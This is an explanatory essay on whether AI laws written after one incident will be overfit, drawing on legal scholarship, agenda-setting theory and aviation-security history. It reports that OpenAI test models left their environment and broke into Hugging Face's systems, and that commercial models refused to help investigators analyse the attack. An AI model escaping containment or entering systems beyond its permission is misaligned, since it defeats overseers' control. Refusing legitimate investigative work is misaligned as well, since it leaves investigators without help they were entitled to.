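# Will AI regulation written after the first major incident be overfit to that incident?

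## What does it mean for a rule to be overfit to an incident?

Governments often regulate a dangerous technology soon after it has caused a disaster. Critics say the resulting laws guard against the last disaster and miss the next one. An *overfit rule* would have prevented or caught the incident that prompted it, but does little about other likely harms of the same technology. The criticism matters for AI in late 2026 because the US Congress may soon legislate with one incident in mind. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes several bills to track AI systems or shut them down. The Senate blocked one of them in September, but advocates hope for more from the next Congress, which sits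 from January 2027 with Democrats in control of both houses.

A bill can arrive just after an incident without being a response to it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The sponsors cited the break-in, but Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything about it publicly. Timing is therefore weak evidence that a rule is overfit, and one has to look at what the rule covers.

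### From statistics to statutes

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches its sample so closely that it captures random variation along with the underlying pattern. Suppose a researcher plots the height of ten plants against the water each one gets, and the true relation is a straight line plus random scatter. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through all ten points, while a straight line will miss most of them. But the line will usually predict the height of an eleventh plant better, because the polynomial's bends follow scatter that will not repeat. The standard check for overfitting is out-of-sample testing, in which researchers fit the model on part of the data and then measure how well it predicts the rest.

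Ayres and Listokin (2026), in *Legal Overfitting*, apply the idea to courts. A judge who tries to reconcile earlier decisions, some of which were partly due to chance, may give weight to facts that had no real bearing on the outcome. The resulting rule explains the old cases well but predicts new ones badly. Ayres and Listokin illustrate this with a statistical model of the fair use defence in copyright law, and they propose that judges use the out-of-sample test.

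A legislature that acts on a first incident has a harder problem, since it has only one case and no others on which to test its rule. Suppose a bank's AI agent answers customers' emails and can move money. A fraudster hides an instruction in an email, the agent follows it, and 3,000 accounts are empty by Monday morning. The incident has many features: a bank, an email, a hidden instruction, an agent that can make payments, no human on duty, and a Sunday night. Some of these caused the loss and others just happened to be there. Without a second incident for comparison, it is harder to tell which are which. Each feature that the drafters write into the statute as a condition makes the statute narrower.

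The one case is also unlikely to be typical. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser observe in *The Trouble with Cases* (2011) that policies are general, so a policymaker needs to know the whole range of situations a rule will govern. The best speed limit, for example, is not the one that would suit the worst driver or the best. A vivid case can distort a policymaker's sense of that range through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone who has just heard of a death from a rattlesnake bite will overestimate such deaths relative to deaths from bee stings. The press also reports what is unusual, so the cases that come to mind tend to be atypical.

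Their main example from the courts is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel suit by an Alabama official over a civil rights advertisement. The advertisement's errors were mostly trivial, and it was doubtful that the official's reputation had suffered. The Supreme Court nonetheless set a demanding standard of proof for all libel suits by public officials, including more ordinary ones in which a newspaper accuses a local politician of financial wrongdoing. Schauer and Zeckhauser find the same tendency in legislatures, most visibly in laws named after victims. The Brady Law on gun control is named after a press secretary wounded by a gunman who was shooting at President Reagan, although gun control aims mostly at professional criminals and domestic violence.

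Schauer and Zeckhauser worry mainly about rules that reach too far. They compare a case to an object that casts a shadow. A sound rule covers situations in the shadow, which closely resemble the case, but policymakers tend to extend it to the penumbra, the half-lit area around the shadow, where the lessons of the case no longer hold. On this account, an outlier does no harm if the rule applies only to similar outliers. The complaint about overfit AI laws is nearly the opposite, that they stay too close to the first incident. Both errors come from mistaking one case for the whole field. A rule that is too broad burdens activities it does not suit, whereas one that is too narrow leaves everything else unguarded, which is serious mainly if legislators then regard the job as done.

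### Where the analogy breaks

Lawmakers know about more than the incident, whereas a curve-fitting program has only its data points. This is the best reason to doubt that a law written after one incident must be overfit to it.

Rule-writers can use theory to anticipate failures. An engineer who knows that a bank's AI agent treats any text it reads as a possible command can predict trouble from web pages and invoices before it happens. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the related argument that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. It notes that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used demands for evidence to delay regulation.

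Lawmakers can also learn more from a single event. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, write that organisations learn from rare events by examining them in more detail or by simulating events that did not occur. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that, after the break-in of July 2026, commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Few people who knew only that an AI had escaped would have thought to ask about that. However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which distinguishes reconstructing one incident's causes from searching for patterns across many, describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

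Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, enlarge the sample further, though less than one might hope. In research that Georgetown University summarises, airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents, but risked wasting the information in others. If regulators behave the same way, they will use near misses to understand the last accident better but learn little about the next kind.

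Relying on experience from other industries can also lead to overfitting. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank AEI, warns that policymakers faced with a new technology tend to substitute the easier problem of regulating an older system they already understand. A legislature that bases its AI rules on aviation may avoid overfitting them to the first AI incident but overfit them to aircraft instead.

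Legal scholars have already debated much of this question in relation to judges. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, questioned the common-law practice of making rules while deciding particular disputes. Sherwin replied that judges widen their view when they consult earlier decisions and look for analogies. Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, observes that legislatures can take a broader view than a court with one case before it, though he thinks courts have less obvious advantages of their own. A legislature can therefore look beyond the incident, but whether it does depends partly on politics. Schauer and Zeckhauser suggest that legislators sometimes knowingly pass a somewhat misdirected law because the public is outraged and wants a response, a motive that has no equivalent in statistical overfitting.

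### Four faults that critics confuse

People who call a law "reactive" or "knee-jerk" may be making any of four complaints. The table illustrates each with an invented response to the bank theft.

| Fault | What is wrong with the rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Overfit rule | It would have prevented or caught the incident but does little about other likely harms | Banks' AI agents must ignore instructions in incoming email |
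| Mistargeted rule | It would not have prevented or caught even this incident | Banks must tell customers when an AI agent is answering them |
| Overreaction | Its costs exceed its benefits, whatever its scope | No business may let an AI agent handle customers' money |
| Lock-in | It persists after its flaws are known, because change is costly or politically hard | A clerk must confirm each AI payment by telephone, even after a better check exists |

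A rule can have one of these faults without the others. Suppose the email rule is cheap and lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it (a sunset clause). It would have stopped the theft, and its only fault is that a fraudster can now hide the instruction in an invoice or a web page. The disclosure rule costs almost nothing and is easy to repeal, but it would not have stopped the fraudster's email from working. The ban would have prevented the theft and many other harms. If it also lapses after two years, its only fault is that it gives up services worth more than the harms it prevents. The telephone rule guards against many kinds of payment fraud and may be worth its cost every year, but it stays in force for a decade after a quicker and safer check becomes available, because the firms that run the call centres lobby to keep it.

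Most of the faults can also occur together. A narrow rule can be an overreaction, for instance if the legislature makes every bank give up email to defeat this one trick. The only two faults that a rule can't combine are being overfit and being mistargeted, because an overfit rule would have stopped the original incident and a mistargeted rule would not.

The distinction matters for remedies. Sunset clauses work against lock-in, as does adaptive regulation, in which regulators plan from the start to collect evidence and revise the rules, but neither makes a law fit better when it passes. The distinction also helps classify objections to current proposals. Giella reports that Bill Gates dismissed talk of a kill switch on the ground that AI systems have not yet reached the point of seizing computers and resisting shutdown. Gates wants mandatory monitoring instead. His objection is closer to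 a charge of mistargeting than of overfitting, so evidence that kill-switch bills are too narrow would neither support nor rebut it.

### When the narrow rule is the better one

A narrow rule can be a good rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology can fail in five ways and one of them has just occurred. A narrow rule would stop 90% of incidents of that type and none of the others, while a broad rule would stop 40% of incidents of every type.

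If all five types are equally likely next time, the narrow rule prevents 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of incidents, and the broad rule prevents 40%. If the type that just occurred instead has a 0.7 probability of being the next one, the narrow rule prevents 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, and the broad rule still prevents 40%. In general, if the type recurs with probability *p*, the narrow rule prevents 0.9*p* of incidents, which equals the broad rule's 40% when *p* ≈ 0.44. Above that value the narrow rule prevents more incidents, so narrowness is a fault only when the first incident is a poor predictor of the next one's type.

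If the four other types of incident do three times as much harm on average as the one that occurred, the probability of recurrence must exceed about 0.71 for the narrow rule to prevent more harm than the broad one. If all five types are equally harmful, but the extra burden of the broad rule is as bad as letting through another 10% of incidents, the broad rule's net benefit falls to 30% and the break-even probability falls to 0.33.

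A legislature could pass both rules. If they work independently and all five types are equally likely, together they prevent about 51% of incidents, more than either does alone. The objection to a narrow law is then that it may use up time, money, and the willingness to legislate again.

*p* is hard to estimate because the first incident alone does not determine it. If we estimate it by counting past incidents, the next one is certain to be of the same type, because every incident so far has been. The Good–Turing method, a standard alternative, estimates the chance of a new type as the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once. After one incident that share is also 100%, so by this method the next incident is certain to be of a new type. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved more generally that without assumptions about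 the underlying distribution, no method can reliably estimate the probability of an outcome outside the sample with an error that is small relative to that probability. Lawmakers have to draw those assumptions from knowledge of the technology, including whether the cause of the incident is still present, whether other companies run similar systems, and whether the developer's repair has made a repeat less likely or imitators have made it more likely.

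The answer also depends on how broadly one defines a type of incident. A type as narrow as "an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a bank's email" may never recur, while "an agent obeys someone it should not" almost certainly will. But a rule that stops 90% of incidents of the broader type is much harder to write.

### Which incident is the first?

The phrase "first major incident" has at least three meanings, which refer to different events. The Hugging Face break-in is far from the first by date, since the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, lists it as number 1604.

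Which incident counts as the first major one depends on how severity is measured. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examines three fatal crashes, among other events, in the history of driverless cars. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how companies and governments respond to AI failures, includes a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Measured by loss of life, these cases are more severe than a break-in at a software company. Someone who reserves "major" for a catastrophe with thousands of victims may think the first major incident hasn't happened yet, and the headline of Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, is consistent with that view.

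The break-in has a much better claim when judged by public attention, at least within its own category. The programmer Simon Willison describes it as the "first widely-reported autonomous cyberattack on another company", which leaves open that less publicised attacks came earlier. Fortune (2026) called it "the first significant autonomous AI hack". Both descriptions need a qualifier, "widely-reported" or "significant", to make the event a first.

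Attention is probably the sense of "major" that matters most for lawmaking, since legislators respond to what they and their voters have heard about. But it is a poor guide to harm. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its recorded collisions fell to almost nothing, yet the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports, shows a rise in driverless-car risk at the same time because coverage of the suspension surged. If "major" instead means "important enough to produce a law", then laws follow major incidents by definition, and the incidents that produced no law are excluded.

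## How does a single event become a law?

An event that attracts attention leads to a law only if somebody has a proposal ready and enough legislators want to pass it before the public loses interest. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of this process in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984. His account bears on overfitting because the proposal that becomes law is often older than the event.

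### Three streams and a window

Kingdon divides policymaking into three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream consists of the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream consists of ideas and proposals, which people inside and outside government develop whether or not anyone in power is interested. The politics stream includes the party balance in government, the demands of interest groups, and the national mood, meaning what elected officials believe the public wants.

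An issue has to gain attention first. Statistics can show that a problem is getting worse, and evaluations can show that a programme is failing, but Kingdon thought that problems often also "need a little push" from a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Next, a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and resources in promoting a change, has to persuade others that a particular proposal would solve the problem. The politics also have to be favourable. The period in which all this can come together, called the policy window, is usually short, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention may move elsewhere before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so people with a finished draft have a large advantage.

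*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, traces Kingdon's multiple streams framework to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which Cohen, March and Olsen described organisations with unclear goals, little time and changing participants. In such an organisation, people who favour a solution may go looking for a problem to attach it to. The work also acknowledges a common criticism that researchers use Kingdon's terms without sharing his definitions. Because Kingdon designed the framework to explain how issues reach the agenda, it explains when a law becomes possible better than it predicts the law's content.

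### What makes an event focus attention

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, replaced it with a set of conditions that researchers could measure:

- The event is sudden. This excludes problems that build up gradually, such as droughts. It also helps the people responsible to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.
- It is relatively rare. Road deaths happen every day and rarely lead the news, while a single airliner crash can become the top story of the year.
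- It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The actual damage can therefore be small, and a near miss can qualify.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest, so there are recognisable victims who can organise.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which leaves officials no head start in preparing a response or playing the problem down.

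Birkland calls an event that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will attract.

He first applied the idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to different kinds of politics. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the damage was highly visible, and public outrage ended a deadlock that had held up oil-spill legislation in Congress for fourteen years. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less tangible effects, the field was already polarised, and the political results were less concrete. Most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda, according to Birkland's later article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), but getting from the agenda to a new law is harder.

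Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), names four conditions for that further step: media attention, importance to a large part of the public, advocacy groups for the issue, and existing policy ideas. Natural disasters often lack advocacy groups. The best time to require safer buildings is when a town is rebuilding, but Birkland observes that people lose interest in prevention just as rebuilding starts and leave the issue to technical experts. Between 1988 and mid-1996, spending by the main federal grant programme for reducing future damage was equal to less than 2% of government spending on general disaster relief. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress raised the programme's budget from 10% to 15% of federal relief per disaster, but states still received nothing until they had suffered a disaster. There was no dedicated fund for prevention until 2000.

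A new event can also lead a government to neglect the lessons of an old one. After the attacks of September 2001, the Federal Emergency Management Agency became part of a department devoted mainly to terrorism, and Birkland concludes that its programmes against natural hazards suffered. He suggests that this weakened the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Even if every law passed after September 2001 had been well designed, moving money and staff to counterterrorism would still have left the country more exposed to other kinds of disaster.

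The sequence critics describe, in which one incident is followed by one law, may be unusual. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites research which found that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that these windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. The federal earthquake act of 1977, for example, addressed concerns from both the Alaska earthquake of 1964 and the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. Lawmakers who wait for a second event can test their rule against more than one case, but they leave people unprotected in the meantime.

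### Vivid events and cascades

The vividness of an incident is reason enough to expect an overfit rule. Because of the availability heuristic, lawmakers who have just seen a vivid event are likely to overestimate the chance that the next one will be of the same type, and so to overrate a narrow rule. Sunstein (2005) argues more generally, in *Precautions against What*, that every precaution creates hazards of its own, so people who want to be cautious must still choose which hazard to guard against. They often choose the one that comes to mind most easily, whatever its actual size.

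The response can become much larger when people also influence one another. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a process with two parts. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the apparent beliefs of others and repeat them, which helps persuade the next person. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet or pretend to agree, because dissent would make them look callous. Each expression of alarm makes the danger easier to call to mind and so more plausible, which prompts further alarm. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies or officials who start the process deliberately.

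Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that the local government had developed over more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Alarming newspaper stories in 1978 led a resident, Lois Gibbs, to organise a campaign, and she and her neighbours later took coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. A health department's figures did little to calm people who could not interpret them, and anyone who questioned the evidence of illness risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up hazardous waste sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein argue that later studies found no abnormal health trends at Love Canal and that the money could have saved far more lives elsewhere.

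If they are right, Superfund was an overreaction, but it was hardly overfit, since it applied to waste sites in general. That breadth owed much to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had been working on an ambitious law before Love Canal drew publicity in 1978. The cascade then supplied the pressure to pass the bill.

A cascade can also end in a narrow result. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, but demand for apples had already collapsed, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States. That response covered only Alar and did not settle whether its substitutes were safer. A cascade makes a strong response likely, but how broad the response is depends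 on whether people see the danger as one product or a whole class of products.

Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that they chose cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases cannot show how often cascades produce bad laws. They also accept that the campaigns behind cascades often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticise Sunstein's wider account of public fear. They argue that people's cultural values shape which dangers they take seriously, so many disputes over risk are partly about values and cannot be settled just by having experts correct errors. On that view, different groups may see different problems in the same accident.

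### Who defines the cause

Birkland found that after a focusing event, interest groups often try to expand the issue or contain it. A company whose equipment has failed will usually prefer to contain it by blaming a fault specific to one site. If legislators accept this explanation, they are likely to pass a rule overfit to that fault. Campaigners will present the same accident as a symptom of an industry-wide problem, which favours a broad rule.

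Others try to shift the blame altogether, and if they succeed, the rule will probably target the wrong problem. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland warns that people tend to favour simple explanations and to deflect blame from the powerful. He gives the example of blaming the Katrina disaster on the "poor decisions" of impoverished people who lived below sea level.

The contest can also end without a law. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States attract intense attention but do not often change policy. On such divisive subjects, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out its opponents.

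The Hugging Face break-in also has several possible explanations, which could all be true at once, and each leads to a different bill. A legislator who blames a badly sealed test environment will want standards for test environments. One who blames the way OpenAI trained its models will want rules on training, and one who thinks outsiders learned too little and too late will want a duty to report.

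### The proposal that was already there

Since a finished draft has such an advantage, the law that follows an event may have little to do with that event. Superfund is one example, and the 1962 amendments to US drug law are another. The amendments' sponsor had begun work before the thalidomide disaster that helped to pass them. The AI Kill Switch Act may become a third example, because a draft of it predates public news of the incident it cites.

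A law based on a proposal drafted before the event is more likely to be broad or mistargeted than overfit, because the drafters could not have copied the event's details. Whether the proposal would have prevented the event is partly luck.

An old proposal may, however, be overfit to an old event. In December 1988 a bomb hidden in a portable stereo destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, and US officials spent years trying to introduce machines that could detect explosives in luggage. *It Takes a Tragedy* (Government Executive, 2003) recounts that they succeeded only after the attacks of September 2001. Two months after those attacks, Congress required the government to screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002. The September hijackers had not put bombs in their luggage, so the requirement was mistargeted as a response to their attacks, although it closed a gap that the Pan Am bombing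 had exposed. The same law created a federal agency to take over airport security, so a single statute can contain some provisions that fit the latest event and others that fit an earlier one.

### Laws that come before the findings

Investigators often need longer to find a cause than a policy window lasts. TWA Flight 800 exploded off the coast of New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The next day, members of Congress called in aviation officials to discuss security screening, although the authorities had no evidence of an attack (Los Angeles Times, *Tragedy Rekindles Debate Over How Much Security Is Enough*). Within 45 days of its creation, a White House commission proposed extensive measures against terrorism, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within a month. According to Kuran and Sunstein, officials privately doubted that terrorists were responsible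 but thought it would seem callous to say so. In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had probably exploded.

The security measures were mistargeted, since none of them would have prevented a fuel-tank explosion. They may still have been worthwhile, because many observers had thought American airport security inadequate before the crash. Kuran and Sunstein doubt that the measures were worthwhile. They put the direct cost to taxpayers at $400 million a year and argue that the inconvenience may have led to deaths by encouraging people to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

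Haste does not always lead to this result. If legislators guess the cause correctly, the rule will at least address the incident. If they know they are guessing, they may write a broad duty that covers several possible causes. An inquiry can also finish in time. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) began work eleven months after the Pan Am bombing and reported the following May, and Congress passed an aviation security act later that year. The bombing had killed 270 people, and the victims' families kept pressing for action, which probably helped keep the window open.

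### Attention without a focusing event

The size of a disaster doesn't reliably predict the regulatory response. In *AI risks are here*, Bracy (2026) reports on a conference panel about "shock events" that might lead governments to regulate AI. Its moderator, Simon MacDougall, said "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation" and that timing, public pressure and media reaction also have an influence. Gill Whitehead, a panellist, said society has very low tolerance for harm to children and predicted that more incidents involving them would lead to more regulation.

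DeLeo and colleagues compared the number of cases in six sets of infectious disease outbreaks with the attention they received over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They measured attention by counting entries in the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members say on the floor of Congress, and stories in the *New York Times*. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 infected nearly 30,000 people but had no statistically significant effect on entries in the *Congressional Record*. Bird flu had a statistically significant effect, although it never infected more than 120 people in a year.

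The researchers also tested COVID-19 against Birkland's definition. It was rare and plainly harmful, but it failed the other conditions. It was not sudden for US policymakers, because China reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, three weeks before the first confirmed American case. The harm was global instead of concentrated. The researchers estimated that health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the public did.

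Yet COVID-19 dominated the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with an increase of almost 70% in *Congressional Record* entries. The increase may have been larger, because in the usual form of their statistical model the coefficient of 0.706 is on a logarithmic scale, which implies that entries roughly doubled (*e*^0.706 ≈ 2.03). Either way, an event can get Congress's attention without meeting Birkland's conditions.

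Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, the first just two days after it was introduced. The laws provided money, testing, sick leave and other relief, but DeLeo and colleagues found none meant to prevent a similar crisis. They studied only the early months of the pandemic and expected broader reforms later. Still, their findings show that a huge shock can lead to many laws without, at first, producing any preventive rule that could be overfit.

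The clearest rise in AI regulation followed a product launch, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In a 2026 online forum post, one writer counted AI regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 and found that they rose from 0.15 a month before the release to 1.00 a month afterwards. News coverage of AI was at its most positive in the same period. The release was sudden, and everyone learned of it at once, but it was not a disaster, so it fits Kingdon's idea of a symbol that catches on better than it fits Birkland's definition.

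These figures are weak evidence that the launch caused the rise. The writer compiled the list of events by hand, so the result depends on one person's judgement of what to include, and the list counts a minor document the same as a major statute. If it covers every month of those years, the rates imply only about 14 events before the launch and 37 after it, so a few omissions from the earlier period would noticeably change the comparison. The writer's statistical tests could not establish whether public attention led to regulation or whether attention, AI capabilities and laws were all rising together.

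Some of the later laws were also in preparation before ChatGPT launched. The European Commission, for instance, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. But the launch led negotiators to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not covered. Lawmakers can therefore fit a rule to a popular product as well as to an accident. If they picture AI as a chatbot that answers questions, they may write little about agents that can break into other companies' computers.

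## Have rules written after one disaster missed the next?

Several famous ones have. After disasters, the United States changed its rules on airport screening, airline pilots, lifeboats and emergency management, but the changes did little to address the next serious failure. The added lifeboats may even have helped capsize a ship. Other rules written after disasters addressed risks well beyond the event that prompted them, and one drug law largely protected the country from the next disaster.

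These stories are easy to oversimplify. A rule may prevent accidents that nobody hears about, and the next failure may have causes that no rule of that kind could have affected.

### Airport screening

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created in November 2001, screens passengers at US airports. Its checkpoint rules are largely responses to particular attacks and plots. The table draws mainly on TSA's own timeline.

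| Date | Method of attack | US response |
|---|---|---|
| December 1988 | Bomb in a checked suitcase | US airlines in Europe and the Middle East must X-ray or search all checked bags |
| September 2001 | Small knives, used to seize aircraft | Ban on knives, reinforced cockpit doors, federal screeners |
| December 2001 | Explosives in shoes | Random shoe inspections from the next day, compulsory screening of all shoes from August 2006 |
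| August 2006 | Liquid explosives in drinks bottles (police foiled the plot) | Ban on liquids the same day, replaced in September by a limit on container size |
| December 2009 | Explosives in underwear | Planned number of body scanners raised from 878 to 1,800 |
| October 2010 | Bombs in printer cartridges, sent as air cargo | Emergency measures for cargo |

The method of attack changed every time. In *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here's how terrorist attacks transformed airport security*, Yamat (2026) cites testimony by Jane Garvey, who headed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2001. Garvey said that on 10 September that year, the agency considered explosives the most dangerous threat to an airliner. That was a reasonable lesson from the 1988 Pan Am bombing, but the hijackers the next day carried knives.

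Richard Reid tried to light explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami on 22 December 2001, and passengers and crew overpowered him. TSA did not make shoe screening compulsory for everyone until 10 August 2006, the day British officials announced that they had foiled the liquids plot. The strictest version of the shoe rule therefore came almost five years after Reid's attempt, in response to a plot that did not involve shoes. In the meantime, Congress had ordered TSA to ban butane lighters, but that ban would not have stopped Reid, because he used matches.

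The shoe and liquids rules would probably have stopped the plots that prompted them. They did not stop Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to set off a bomb in his underwear as his flight approached Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. The metal detectors then in use could not detect plastic explosives under clothing.

TSA already knew about that method. *Aviation Security* (2007), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, describes TSA's response after two Russian airliners exploded in August 2004. Investigators believed that Chechen women had hidden the bombs under their clothes, and in September TSA introduced a more invasive pat-down of the torso. By December it had switched to a less invasive one, after complaints from passengers and a review of information about the threat. So screeners looked closely at shoes and bottles partly because passengers tolerated those checks more readily than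 invasive pat-downs.

Lord (2010) testified for GAO in *Aviation Security* that it was unclear whether the new scanners, introduced in response to Abdulmutallab's underwear bomb, would have detected it. TSA had not compared the costs and benefits of its expanded scanner plan, and the additional staff alone could cost up to $2.4 billion over the machines' lifetime. Still, scanning for anything hidden under clothing covers more threats than a rule about shoes. In August 2010 TSA met a legal requirement to screen all cargo on domestic passenger aircraft, but the next plot, two months later, placed printer-cartridge bombs on inbound cargo aircraft, which the requirement did not cover.

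It is harder to tell whether the checkpoint rules have worked. Undercover investigators still got bomb components past screeners after the liquids rule took effect, according to another GAO report, *Aviation Security* (2007). Fortune (2017) reports that screeners failed about 80% of undercover tests in 2017 and 95% in 2015. These tests measure how often screeners miss things, but they can't measure how many attackers the rules deter.

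*An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes a dispute between two experts over what has improved aviation security since 2001. Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who coined the term "security theater", credits most of the improvement to reinforced cockpit doors and to passengers who now know to fight back. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, replies that passengers may not realise a hijacking is under way and that the next attackers may bring guns or explosives. He also points to universal screening, which began in January 1973. Hijackings of US airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Screening may not explain the whole drop, because in February 1973 the United States and Cuba, then hijackers' favourite destination, agreed to prosecute or return hijackers.

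Terrorists also choose their methods with the rules in mind. A check on shoes could stop every shoe bomb and still leave the next attacker to try something else. The attacks since 2001 are therefore consistent with overfit rules, but also with rules that each closed one route and pushed attackers towards a less reliable one. Reid's bomb and Abdulmutallab's both failed to explode properly.

Even the cockpit door Schneier praises, which was meant to keep hijackers out, made it harder to stop a pilot from deliberately crashing the plane. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

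### The end of the shoe rule

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, dropped the shoe rule on 8 July 2025, in what looked like the end of nineteen years of lock-in. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) reports that Secretary Kristi Noem said screening technology had "changed dramatically".

The department's inspector general then cast doubt on Noem's explanation. Investigators found in undercover tests that TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department let only 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, see a key finding. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that the department disputes the inspector general's claims. In April 2026, Senator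 Tammy Duckworth demanded that TSA restore the rule.

If the inspector general is right, the shoe rule was narrow but still useful, and the government abolished it without knowing whether anything had replaced it. TSA had also lacked evidence for earlier changes. GAO found that when TSA tested seven proposed screening procedures in 2005, TSA generally did not collect the data needed to tell whether they would achieve their purpose.

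It is clearer how the liquids rule could be retired. Price told Fortune (2025) that the X-ray machines at most airports had difficulty telling one liquid from another. Newer scanners build a three-dimensional image, and Scientific American reports that Heathrow began allowing containers of up to two litres after installing these scanners throughout the airport. Margolis (2026) reports in *TSA weighs major change to frustrating airport security rule for some travelers* that TSA was considering letting travellers take full water bottles through some checkpoints. The rule has lasted twenty years, but airports lacked a good substitute for much of that time, so its age alone is weak evidence of lock-in.

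### The 1,500-hour rule for pilots

Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Shortly before the stall, the plane's stick shaker had vibrated the control column to warn that the wings were about to lose lift. The captain pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified this response as the probable cause. It also blamed both pilots' failure to monitor their airspeed and the airline's inadequate procedures. The instruments had shown the danger in time for the pilots to act, according to NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022).

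Congress passed an airline safety law less than eighteen months later, and President Obama signed it on 1 August 2010. The law directed the FAA to require every airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate by August 2013 (FAA, 2013). This raised the minimum flying experience for first officers (co-pilots) from 250 hours to 1,500, according to AviationPros' *FAA Boosts Aviation Safety with New Pilot Qualification Standards* (2013).

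Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance* reports that the Colgan captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer had 2,244. The new minimum would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit, so it was mistargeted as a response to this crash. Most of the captain's experience was in other aircraft, and Defense Daily reports that he had only 110 hours on the type that crashed. The NTSB found that the airline had not adequately trained either pilot for an unexpected stall and should have singled out the captain for extra training. The Christian Science Monitor's *Probe blames pilot errors for Colgan Air's Buffalo crash* reports that Colgan had no formal programme for weak pilots.

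Congress acted before an FAA committee on first officers' qualifications had reported. The FAA set up the committee in July 2010, and the law came into force within weeks, according to FAA's *N 8900.225* (2013). The agency then asked the committee to take account of the new requirements, and the committee reported in September. However, the NTSB had finished investigating the crash in February, so legislators already knew how many hours the pilots had flown.

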